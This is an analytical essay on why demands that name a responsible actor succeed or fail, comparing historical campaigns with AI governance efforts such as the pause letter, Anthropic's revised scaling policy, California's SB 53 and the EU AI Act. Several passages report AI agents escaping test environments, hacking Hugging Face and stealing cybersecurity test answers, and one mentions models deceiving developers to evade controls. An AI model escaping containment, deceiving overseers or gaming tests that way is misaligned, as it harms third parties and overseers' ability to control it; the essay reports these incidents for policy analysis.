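Some well-known campaigns that named who had to act still failed. In the early 1980s, the American campaign for a nuclear freeze asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour the next year. Neither government adopted the freeze. Both had the power to stop, but each feared falling behind the other.

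A later appeal much like the 1974 letter failed. In 2015 a group of scientists that included Berg and his co-signatory David Baltimore urged researchers not to create babies from genetically edited embryos while society discussed the risks. In 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Most researchers had held back, as they had in 1974, but one exception was enough to defeat the appeal's purpose.

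The animal welfare movement provides a closer comparison, because many of the same campaigners have used the same methods to ask for something harder than going cage-free. The Better Chicken Commitment asks companies to give chickens raised for meat more space, better housing and less painful slaughter, to use slower-growing breeds, and to allow independent checks. Faunalytics found that companies had met only 6 percent of these pledges due by 2025, compared with 64 percent of the cage-free pledges.

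The gap may be smaller than it looks, because 76 percent of companies with chicken pledges due by 2025 had not reported their progress, and the chicken campaign is younger than the one for cage-free eggs. But the companies were named and had accepted the request, so the two rates suggest that the difficulty of the task matters a great deal. British companies have made progress on space and living conditions but resisted slower-growing breeds, which cost producers more. A supermarket that promises better chicken also needs breeders, farmers and slaughterhouses to change. In the Netherlands, the whole chicken industry has met a higher standard, which Faunalytics attributes to cooperation along the supply chain.

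The sociologist William Gamson sampled campaigns more fairly in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). Gamson studied 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945, drawn at random from a long list and including obscure failures. By definition, each group had a target outside its own supporters. About half won new benefits for the people they represented, and about four in ten collapsed without winning benefits or recognition. Groups that wanted to remove their opponents from power did especially badly.

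Gamson's sample shows that having a target is far from enough. It doesn't show how much a more precise target helps, because Gamson did not compare groups that named an office with groups that named only "the government" or "the employers". The sample also includes only groups that historians mentioned, so the true failure rate was probably higher. When Jack Goldstone reanalysed the sample in 1980, he found that tactics and organization explained little once he accounted for the groups' goals, and that timing mattered more. If he is right, ACT UP's choice of an agency already under pressure to move faster may have mattered as much as its handbook.

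### What the successes had besides a name

Most of the successful campaigns asked for a first step that the addressee could take alone, as the table shows. The autonomous weapons campaign differs most clearly from the others on this point.

| Campaign | Could the addressee take the first step alone? | Could outsiders see whether it had? | What did refusal cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Partly for scientists; yes for the NIH | Mostly standing with colleagues |
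| AIDS drugs | Yes, for many demands | Yes, in published rules | Protests and bad press |
| Cage-free eggs | Yes, by changing what it bought | Often only if the company reported | Bad press; legal penalties in some US states |
| Landmines | Yes, once Canada offered a separate treaty | Yes, through reports and an outside survey | Embarrassment |
| Autonomous weapons | No, any of 128 members could block joint rules | Yes | Little for the main military powers |

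A government could ban autonomous weapons in its own army without waiting for the convention, but the governments most likely to do that are not the ones whose weapons worry campaigners most. With landmines, by contrast, enough of the willing governments had mines of their own to give up.

The successful campaigns also addressed people or governments that were already partly willing to act. Scientists who had developed gene splicing signed the letter that asked for a pause, the vice-president wanted faster drug approval, and Canada was looking for governments to join a ban. Campaigners may have chosen these addressees because they were willing, which makes it hard to credit the successes to naming them. A campaign with an unwilling addressee will probably succeed less often than these cases suggest.

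The consequences of refusing seem to matter more when the request demands a large sacrifice. Berg's committee could not penalize anyone, and did not need to, because the pause was short and colleagues shared the burden. Supermarkets had years of profits to protect, and some kept their pledges only where state law forced them to. Campaigns that ask AI companies to delay a profitable model probably resemble the supermarket case more than the biologists'.

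Precise wording helped mainly by making failure visible. It is clear that Kroger missed a 2025 deadline to sell only cage-free eggs, but nobody could tell whether a biologist had "carefully weighed" an experiment. Visible failure gives campaigners a reason to go back to whoever they named, as they have done with the companies that deleted their pledges.

Someone has to keep working after the first request. Berg and Roblin helped organize the meeting they had called for, and landmine campaigners kept monitoring governments after the treaty took effect. But campaigners on autonomous weapons have also kept going for 13 years, so persistence isn't enough when those asked to act can refuse with few consequences.

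## What happened to AI demands that named an actor

Since 2023, people worried about AI have made demands of companies, governments, agencies, legislatures, state officials, courts and planning boards. No leading company paused because of an open letter, and governments are about to miss a deadline for an international agreement. But two state attorneys general won safety conditions from OpenAI, and California can now fine a developer that breaks its own safety rules. Nearly all these demands made clear who should act, so something else must explain most of the difference in results.

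### The letter to "all AI labs"

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

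No leading lab announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and in July Musk launched an AI company, xAI. OpenAI came closest to what the signatories wanted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he complained that the letter lacked technical detail, and he did not present OpenAI's schedule as a response to it. Someone measuring uptake could count OpenAI as complying even if the letter had not affected its plans.

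The labs also had excuses to put off a pause. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used for GPT-4, so another lab could not be sure whether its own next model would be more powerful than GPT-4. Each lab could reply that a pause had to include everyone and that nobody else had stopped.

Whether a letter that said more clearly who must act would have worked depends on what the labs wanted. A lab that preferred a pause to a race, as long as its rivals paused too, mainly needed assurance that they would, and a named convener might have arranged that. But a lab that hoped to overtake its rivals during the pause would have kept training even if they promised to stop, and only an enforcer could have prevented that.

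More than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned on 29 July 2026 that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. They feared that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. But signing a warning is a much smaller commitment than stopping a training run, so their signatures don't show what their companies would do if rivals offered to pause.

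### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven AI companies had accepted eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Nine more companies joined later. The terms left the companies a good deal of room. Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than anything already released, so a company could skip the promised tests for a model that only matched its competitors'.

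In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that a company had published no evidence, so it may have good security that it has not disclosed. Some signatories, such as Adobe and Palantir, did not develop frontier models, which may have lowered the average.

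The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 had a clearer deadline. Each company promised that by the Paris summit of February 2025 it would publish a framework explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do about them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI website, gives the number of signatories as 20. By the end of 2025, METR, a research group that tests AI models, had found that 12 companies had published such policies.

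The deadline made delays easy to spot. xAI published only a draft before the Paris summit, said it would finish within three months, missed that date too, and published its framework in August 2025. It is harder to tell whether a company has broken a promise that has no deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 before publishing a safety report on it. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about testing, but Google said it was honouring its commitments.

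### Anthropic rewrites its own duty

Anthropic had published a policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The policy set capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer.

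Anthropic knew its own models and staff, so its policy could specify what would trigger a pause and put a particular officer in charge. Few outsiders could have been so precise. The policy also seems to have affected what the company did. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards against weapons misuse because it could not rule out that the model had reached the capability level at which the policy required them.

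But a company can change a duty it set for itself. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new one as more flexible. An executive told *Time* that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". If only the most careful company stopped, a less careful one might take the lead, and the world might be no safer.

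GovAI adds that Anthropic was concerned about perverse incentives. A company that must stop whenever it finds its safeguards inadequate has a reason to find them adequate. Anthropic (2026) presented the update as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new policy includes risk reports and external review.

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Some decided that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Some of them had urged the critic to hold the company to it.

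The critics have a good case on the main point. AI companies were already racing when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, and a pledge to pause only matters when a company has something to lose by pausing. Anthropic knew that it was the one that had to act, and it had the power to stop, so neither confusion nor inability explains the change, which the company itself attributes to competition.

The change also altered whom the policy addresses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety" first in its contents and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic now addresses part of its policy to companies across the industry, most of which it has no power over. Anthropic lists three later versions, from April and May 2026, for a total of eight since September 2023.

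### Red lines by the end of 2026

Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. Governments could bind all the companies at once. On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, campaigners called on governments to agree on red lines, meaning prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. The organizers argued in their launch press release (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) that separate national efforts would not be enough.

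The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. It asks governments to have an agreement in operation, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026, but it does not define the red lines. The campaign gives examples, such as banning AI from launching nuclear weapons, without endorsing any particular one, and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

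The organizers' plan included a statement at a summit in India in February 2026 and a UN consultation in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them. Even if every step had gone to plan, governments would only have been starting to negotiate a treaty when the call wanted it in force.

No such agreement existed by 5 December 2026. The campaign had met diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries, where participants kept identifying the same six areas of risk. Its account of its progress lists this work and statements of support from several leaders, but no red line that governments adopted in response.

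The closest thing to a response came exactly a year after the launch, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of frontier AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they asked AI companies to test models before release and let qualified outsiders assess them. They also asked governments and regional bodies to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to consider creating a body to set standards and check compliance.

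The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so the governments with the most direct power over them did not join the request.

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate mentioned AI, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. Lack of attention therefore doesn't explain why these demands went unmet. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told a Security Council meeting that month that international talks on AI must not turn into global governance. He was rejecting the goal itself, so sending the request to a different American official would probably not have helped. The United States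 did reach a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents.

Governments also disagree about much smaller steps. In November 2026 a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports objections from the United States and the European Union. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. So countries that want rules for AI can vote against a particular text.

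Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. A partial test came in July 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The 21 countries cited incidents of this kind in their September call, and the breach may have helped persuade them. The US government still did not accept global rules, though it might after a more damaging incident.

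Campaigners may now have to work towards a later date. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with credible and independent oversight. He can't penalize governments that don't do so. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and that the companies building them must be accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

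### Orders to federal agencies

A president has far more power over federal agencies than the UN has over states, but a review cited in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) could confirm the implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements. The reviewers, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford, searched public records for evidence that agencies had carried out two executive orders and a 2020 law. Nearly nine in ten of the agencies they examined had not published a plan that one of the orders required.

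Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, so the true rate could be higher. But agencies risked little by ignoring the requirements, and the researchers thought many lacked the leadership and resources for the job. The review is evidence that a named body can fail to meet even a legal duty when nobody follows up.

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI had more support from senior officials. It gave named agencies about 150 tasks, most with deadlines, and a year later the White House announced that the agencies had finished more than 100 on schedule. This count was the government's assessment of its own work, so it isn't comparable with the Stanford figure. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

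A 2024 memorandum required agencies to tell people when AI had affected certain decisions about them and, in some cases, to let them opt out. Gaikwad and colleagues point out that its April 2025 replacement kept the requirements for inventories of AI systems, human oversight and appeals, but removed notice and the right to opt out. Both documents applied to agencies, but the agencies' duties changed under the new president.

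Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned many of its recommendations to named agencies, with mixed results. It asked the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate Chinese models, and the centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models about ten weeks later. An executive order in May 2025 had given the White House science office 90 days to revise the framework for screening synthetic DNA orders, but screening was still not mandatory in mid-2026. The centre could test a model on its own, but mandatory screening affects many laboratories and suppliers.

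North Carolina may provide a better test. Its July 2026 AI roadmap gives every recommendation an owner and a date, according to Gaikwad and colleagues, who interviewed nine members of the state's AI council. Many of the dates fall in 2027, so it is too early to know how many the owners will meet. Even when an agency has a duty, the public may be unable to enforce it. The state already directs its agencies to notify people its AI systems may affect, but the directive, by its own terms, creates no enforceable right.

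### California's second attempt

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which specified who must comply and who would enforce it. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which was written by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Both bills needed the approval of the same legislature and governor, so naming those actors can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed.

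There are at least three plausible reasons why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing the earlier bill. SB 53 imposes lighter duties, mostly to disclose information, and does not mandate audits. Wiener also drew on a report by an expert group that Newsom had set up after the veto. Finally, Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

The law took effect in January 2026. It places its heaviest duties on developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing power and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on new models, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of these incidents. Schwab and colleagues found that nobody had this job in the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

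SB 53 also makes a large developer's own promises enforceable by letting the Attorney General seek up to $1 million for each failure to follow its published framework. The company may change the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. These frameworks therefore influenced legislation even where companies later weakened them.

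Anthropic publishes a separate framework to comply with SB 53, so not everything in its voluntary policy is enforceable. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it. The Attorney General does not appear to have announced any penalty by early December 2026, but a few months without one could mean either that companies are complying or that the state isn't checking. Congress could still override SB 53, although Gaikwad and colleagues report that it has not done so.

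### Europe's new powers

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

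On 4 December 2026 Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, the Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they contained and tested their models.

If the investigations go ahead, they will begin about four months after the Commission gained its powers. But the July breach gave the Commission an obvious reason to act, so it isn't clear how quickly it would have investigated a less public failure. The companies may also have a defence, because the Act exempts much research and testing done before a product goes on the market, and some lawyers think this covers the incidents. In that case the law would name the right companies and a powerful enforcer but not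 cover the stage of development at which the agents escaped.

### Two attorneys general and OpenAI

In late 2024 OpenAI, which was controlled by a charity, announced a restructuring plan that would have taken away most of the charity's control. In April 2025 more than 30 people, including former OpenAI employees and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter called "Not For Private Gain". They asked Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, to keep the charity in control. State attorneys general oversee charities, and OpenAI has its headquarters in California and is incorporated in Delaware.

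Within two weeks OpenAI announced that it would. In October 2025 both officials agreed not to oppose a revised restructuring after OpenAI accepted conditions. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's board, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. The foundation held about 26 percent of the company. The letter's signatories got only part of what they wanted, because the new structure removed the limits on investors' profits, which they had listed among the safeguards at risk.

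OpenAI was also under pressure from sources other than the letter. Elon Musk had sued the company in 2024, Jennings was already reviewing the plan, and a coalition of California charities had written to Bonta in January 2025. When OpenAI changed the plan in May, it credited discussions with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general. The two officials might well have demanded similar terms without the letter.

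The attorneys general were in an unusually strong position because OpenAI needed something from them. Investors had made billions of dollars in funding conditional on the restructuring, and a lawsuit from either state could have delayed it for months. The need for several separate approvals, which Pressman and Wildavsky call clearance points, usually holds a proposal back, but here it helped the people who wanted to stop one. The letter's signatories needed only one attorney general to object. If each independently had a 40 percent chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would have been 64 percent (1 − 0.6²), compared with 16 percent if the signatories had needed both.

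### A lawsuit over a chatbot

A lawsuit has to name a defendant, and the defendant has to respond. In American federal court, a company normally has 21 days to answer after receiving the complaint, and it can lose by default if it ignores the case. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed a dangerous product and marketed it to children. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had hired them and licensed Character.AI's technology.

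In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of the case. That October Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the company was responsible.

Garcia's lawsuit was one of several causes of the change. Other families had sued, and the Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. California passed a law on them in October, and the day before Character.AI's announcement, two US senators introduced a bill to ban them for minors. The company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. All these pressures fell on a few identifiable companies, and Character.AI could change its product without waiting for its competitors.

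Courts are also much better suited to demands about harm that has already happened. Garcia could show a specific harm to a particular person, but someone who fears that a future model will escape human control has no injury to bring to court yet.

### Local boards and data centres

The AI industry also depends on councils and planning boards, which decide whether companies can build data centres in their areas. The success of local opponents shows how much power a minor public body can have when a project needs its consent. It isn't evidence that AI safety campaigns work, because most of these opponents are worried about electricity bills, water, noise and land.

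Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion of American data center projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. News reports often give only the $64 billion total. The figures count each project at its full planned value, so they don't measure how much money companies lost, and local opposition may not be the only reason a project was blocked or delayed.

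In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a large data centre called Project Blue, after residents objected to its demand for water and power. This was a clear victory for the residents, but a limited one, because the council had no power to keep the data centre out of the county. The developer then pursued the project outside the city, with a cooling system that needed less water.

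This is a serious limit for AI safety. A company that can't build in one town can train the same model somewhere else. If the data centre moves, residents have protected their water supply, but people who fear the model itself have only delayed it.

### The cases side by side

The table covers well-known cases rather than a random sample, so the share of successes in it says little about AI demands in general.

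| Demand | Addressee | Deadline | Enforcer | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training for six months | All AI labs | Immediately | None | No leading lab announced a pause |
| White House commitments | 16 companies | None | None | Average score a little over half |
| Publish safety frameworks | 20 signatories at Seoul | February 2025 | None | Twelve companies had policies by the end of 2025 |
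| Pause if safeguards fall behind | Anthropic | Before the next capability level | Anthropic itself | Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 |
| Agree on red lines | Governments | End of 2026 | None yet | No agreement |
| 45 federal AI requirements | US agencies | Varied | The president and Congress, with little follow-up | Researchers could verify fewer than 40 percent |
| Pass SB 53 | California's legislature and governor | None | Attorney General, once it was law | In force since January 2026; no penalty apparent |
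| EU rules on general-purpose AI | Developers | August 2025 for new models | European Commission, since August 2026 | Investigations of two companies reportedly planned |
| Keep OpenAI's charity in control | Two attorneys general | Before the restructuring | The same two officials | The charity kept control, but profit limits went |
| Compensation for harm from a chatbot | Character.AI, its founders and Google | Court dates | Federal court | Limits on under-18s, then a settlement |
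| Refuse data centres | Local boards | The date of each vote | The boards themselves | Some projects blocked, more delayed or moved |

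## Choosing the actor and writing the request

An author choosing whom to address has to ask who ought to act and, separately, who can. The two attorneys general who won concessions from OpenAI met both conditions, because they were responsible for overseeing charities and could delay the company's restructuring. Often one party is responsible and another is able to act. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to KQED. OpenAI was responsible for its agents, but in those first days Hugging Face was better able to report the attack.

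### Whom experts hold responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries who is responsible for dealing with 24 risks. In September 2025 the experts rated seven types of actor on each risk, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The study used the Delphi method, so in October and again in November the experts saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each risk.

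Developers of general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) did for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI usually got a 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus only if more than 60 percent of the experts chose the median and at least 90 percent were within one point of it. The experts agreed most about who was primarily responsible and least about actors with moderate responsibility. Infrastructure providers, which supply computing power or data, were one difficult case. Saeri and colleagues think more evidence would not settle such cases, because the experts disagree about how much to blame a company that contributes to a harm only indirectly.

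The ratings are less useful for judging who can act, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked experts for one number to cover all three. An expert who thinks a cloud company could easily cut off a dangerous customer but has no duty to might give the company a 3, and so might an expert who thinks it has the duty but can't tell which customers are dangerous.

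An author can still use the results to draw up a shortlist of actors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Responsibility* page shows how each type of actor was rated for each risk. But "governance actors" is a class whose members have very different powers. A regulator may be able to fine a company, while a standards body usually can't. The experts also weren't asked which measures would work, and 79 percent of them came from Europe or North America.

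### What each kind of actor can do

Companies can act fastest. In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. No legislature had to vote on the pause. But a company can't bind its rivals, and it can reverse its decision just as quickly.

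A legislature can bind every company in its jurisdiction, set penalties and pay for inspectors, but it needs many people to agree. California's SB 53 took almost nine months to become law, from 7 January to 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The governor negotiated changes and signed the final version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

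Regulators can often act within months, but only with the powers the law gives them, which differ from place to place. New York's law creates an office that can issue regulations, possibly including extra reporting requirements. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules only about which federal requirements count as equivalent to the state's. An author who wants companies to report near misses could write to the new office in New York, but would have to persuade the legislature in California.

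Governors and presidents can also give orders to their own agencies. In September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face breach became public, Governor Newsom told California agencies to write new AI safety plans. These revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A later governor can cancel such an order. Gaikwad and colleagues compared ways of letting people challenge decisions made with AI and found that protections that depended on the executive arrived quickly but were easy to revoke, while those in statutes took longer and lasted. Lawmakers can still delay statutory duties, as the European Union did when it postponed those for some high-risk AI systems until December 2027.

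Courts can award compensation or order someone to stop, but only after someone with the right to sue brings a case. Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI took about 15 months to reach a settlement. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, and SB 53 lets some safety employees ask for one if their company punishes them for raising safety concerns. But if a company fails to report an incident, only California's Attorney General can sue it for the penalty.

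Members of the public can vote, write to their representatives and supply information. Anyone may report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public. People can't use records requests to see what companies have reported. Legislators and the governor may see the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025).

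### Matching actors to actions

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, developed a way for people without special expertise to propose who should do what. A stakeholder-action pair is simply an actor joined to an action, such as "schools" and "teach pupils to recognize AI-generated content". The method has five steps:

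1. The researchers chose ten harms that generative AI might cause in news and media, such as misinformation and unemployment. They illustrated each with short stories, written by a language model and set in the United States five years in the future.
2. In the first survey, 40 people each read three stories. For each story they suggested four pairs that might prevent the harm, which produced about 480 suggestions.
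3. The researchers merged similar suggestions and removed those that no policy could carry out, such as asking families to confront a relative who was addicted to AI content. This left 228 pairs, covering 12 types of actor and 41 actions.
4. They turned each pair into a sentence with "should". In a second survey, 86 people rated how much they agreed with a selection of these sentences, and whether each was a low, medium or high priority.
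5. A language model condensed the results into one-page fact sheets for policymakers, and a policy expert on the team checked them.

The actors people thought of first were not always the ones whose actions they valued most. Government appeared in 27 percent of the 228 pairs, more than any other actor. But among the five highest-priority pairs for each harm, government appeared in only 10 percent, behind news publishers (36 percent), technology companies (22 percent) and schools (18 percent). The suggestion that technology companies should need users' consent to train personalization algorithms on their data came up only once, but it was among the highest priorities for its harm.

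Barnett and colleagues describe their results as raw material. Their participants did not represent the American public, and nobody checked the suggestions against existing laws. Some suggestions were impractical, and others could be dangerous, such as having the government punish people for spreading false information, which a ruling party could use against its critics. The researchers also hadn't tried the fact sheets on any policymakers. The ratings only partly narrow the choice, because people gave nearly half of the items high priority.

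Anyone copying the method should change the third step. Participants often named specific actors, such as Congress, Meta or Twitter, but the researchers merged these into broad categories such as "government" so that they could count them. That is reasonable for a survey, but it removes the specific names that a recommendation needs. An author could count by category and use the original names in the final text.

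### Two handoffs

Naming an actor and an action doesn't show what will make the actor carry it out. Gaikwad and colleagues describe two handoffs that a plan has to make. An implementation handoff identifies who will act and by when. An enforcement handoff identifies the later statute, budget line, agency rule or contract clause that will create a duty or a right.

To apply the distinction, an author writes down each recommendation's owner and date. The author then looks for the later document that will make the recommendation binding, and checks whether it imposes a duty only on the agency or also gives affected people a right they can enforce. If no such document exists, the author can ask for one next.

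North Carolina's AI roadmap includes an implementation handoff for all 25 of its recommendations. But Gaikwad and colleagues found no enforcement handoff in the provisions they examined on the state's own AI systems. One recommendation, due by March 2027, is to disclose when AI plays a part in deciding who is eligible for benefits. The roadmap names an owner for this recommendation but no rule that would let an applicant insist on being told. An enforcement handoff could be an agency rule requiring every decision letter to state whether the agency used AI, and letting an applicant appeal if the letter omits this.

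The roadmap does better on fraud, privacy and child safety, where it promises the legislature a package of proposals in 2027. A member of the state's AI council explained why the difference matters: "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates." Still, officials may be planning rules they haven't announced. Applicants also have a general right to appeal benefits decisions, though they are unlikely to question the AI if they don't know about it.

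### One demand, three requests

The recommendation "Serious AI incidents should be reported promptly" is hard to act on because it doesn't specify who should report, to whom, how soon, or which incidents are serious.

The last of these mattered most in the Hugging Face breach. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported for Mission Local that about 700 AI agents joined the attack to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

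The law covers four kinds of incident. Two involve theft of a model or loss of control over it, and count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that the first three did not apply to the breach and that it was doubtful whether the fourth did.

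OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway, and Hugging Face told law enforcement. But The National (2026) could not establish whether anyone had notified the White House or the federal cybersecurity agencies. SB 53 apparently set no deadline for an incident of this kind, so a shorter deadline alone would not have helped.

The table divides the demand into three requests. Each has five parts: the addressee's power to act, the action, a deadline, proof that others can check, and a consequence for failing. The dates are examples.

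| Part | OpenAI | California's legislature | California's Office of Emergency Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | It controls its models, its records and its published safety framework | It can amend SB 53, with the governor's signature | It receives and reviews incident reports |
| Action | Promise in the framework to tell the office and the victim within 72 hours if its models enter an outside system without permission | Require such reports from all frontier developers, even if nobody is hurt | Invite voluntary reports, including from victims, and set a procedure for passing on urgent ones |
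| Deadline | 31 January 2027 | Introduce a bill by 15 February 2027 and vote by mid-September | 1 April 2027 |
| Proof | The published framework, and a yearly list of incidents with the dates of discovery and report | The bill and the recorded votes | The published procedure, and yearly figures on reports and response times |
| Consequence | A penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the promise | Criticism from voters and the press | Questions at a public hearing, and possibly in the budget |

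OpenAI would find it awkward to refuse, because in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It can report more without waiting for the legislature. Putting the promise in its framework would also provide a way to enforce it, because SB 53 makes a large developer's framework enforceable. OpenAI could later remove the promise, but it would have to do so publicly.

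A request addressed to "the legislature" still lets each member wait for another to act. The request should go first to one person, such as the chair of the Assembly committee on privacy and consumer protection, who can agree or refuse to introduce the bill. The chair can't guarantee that the bill will pass, so the author also needs a list of the other people whose votes it requires.

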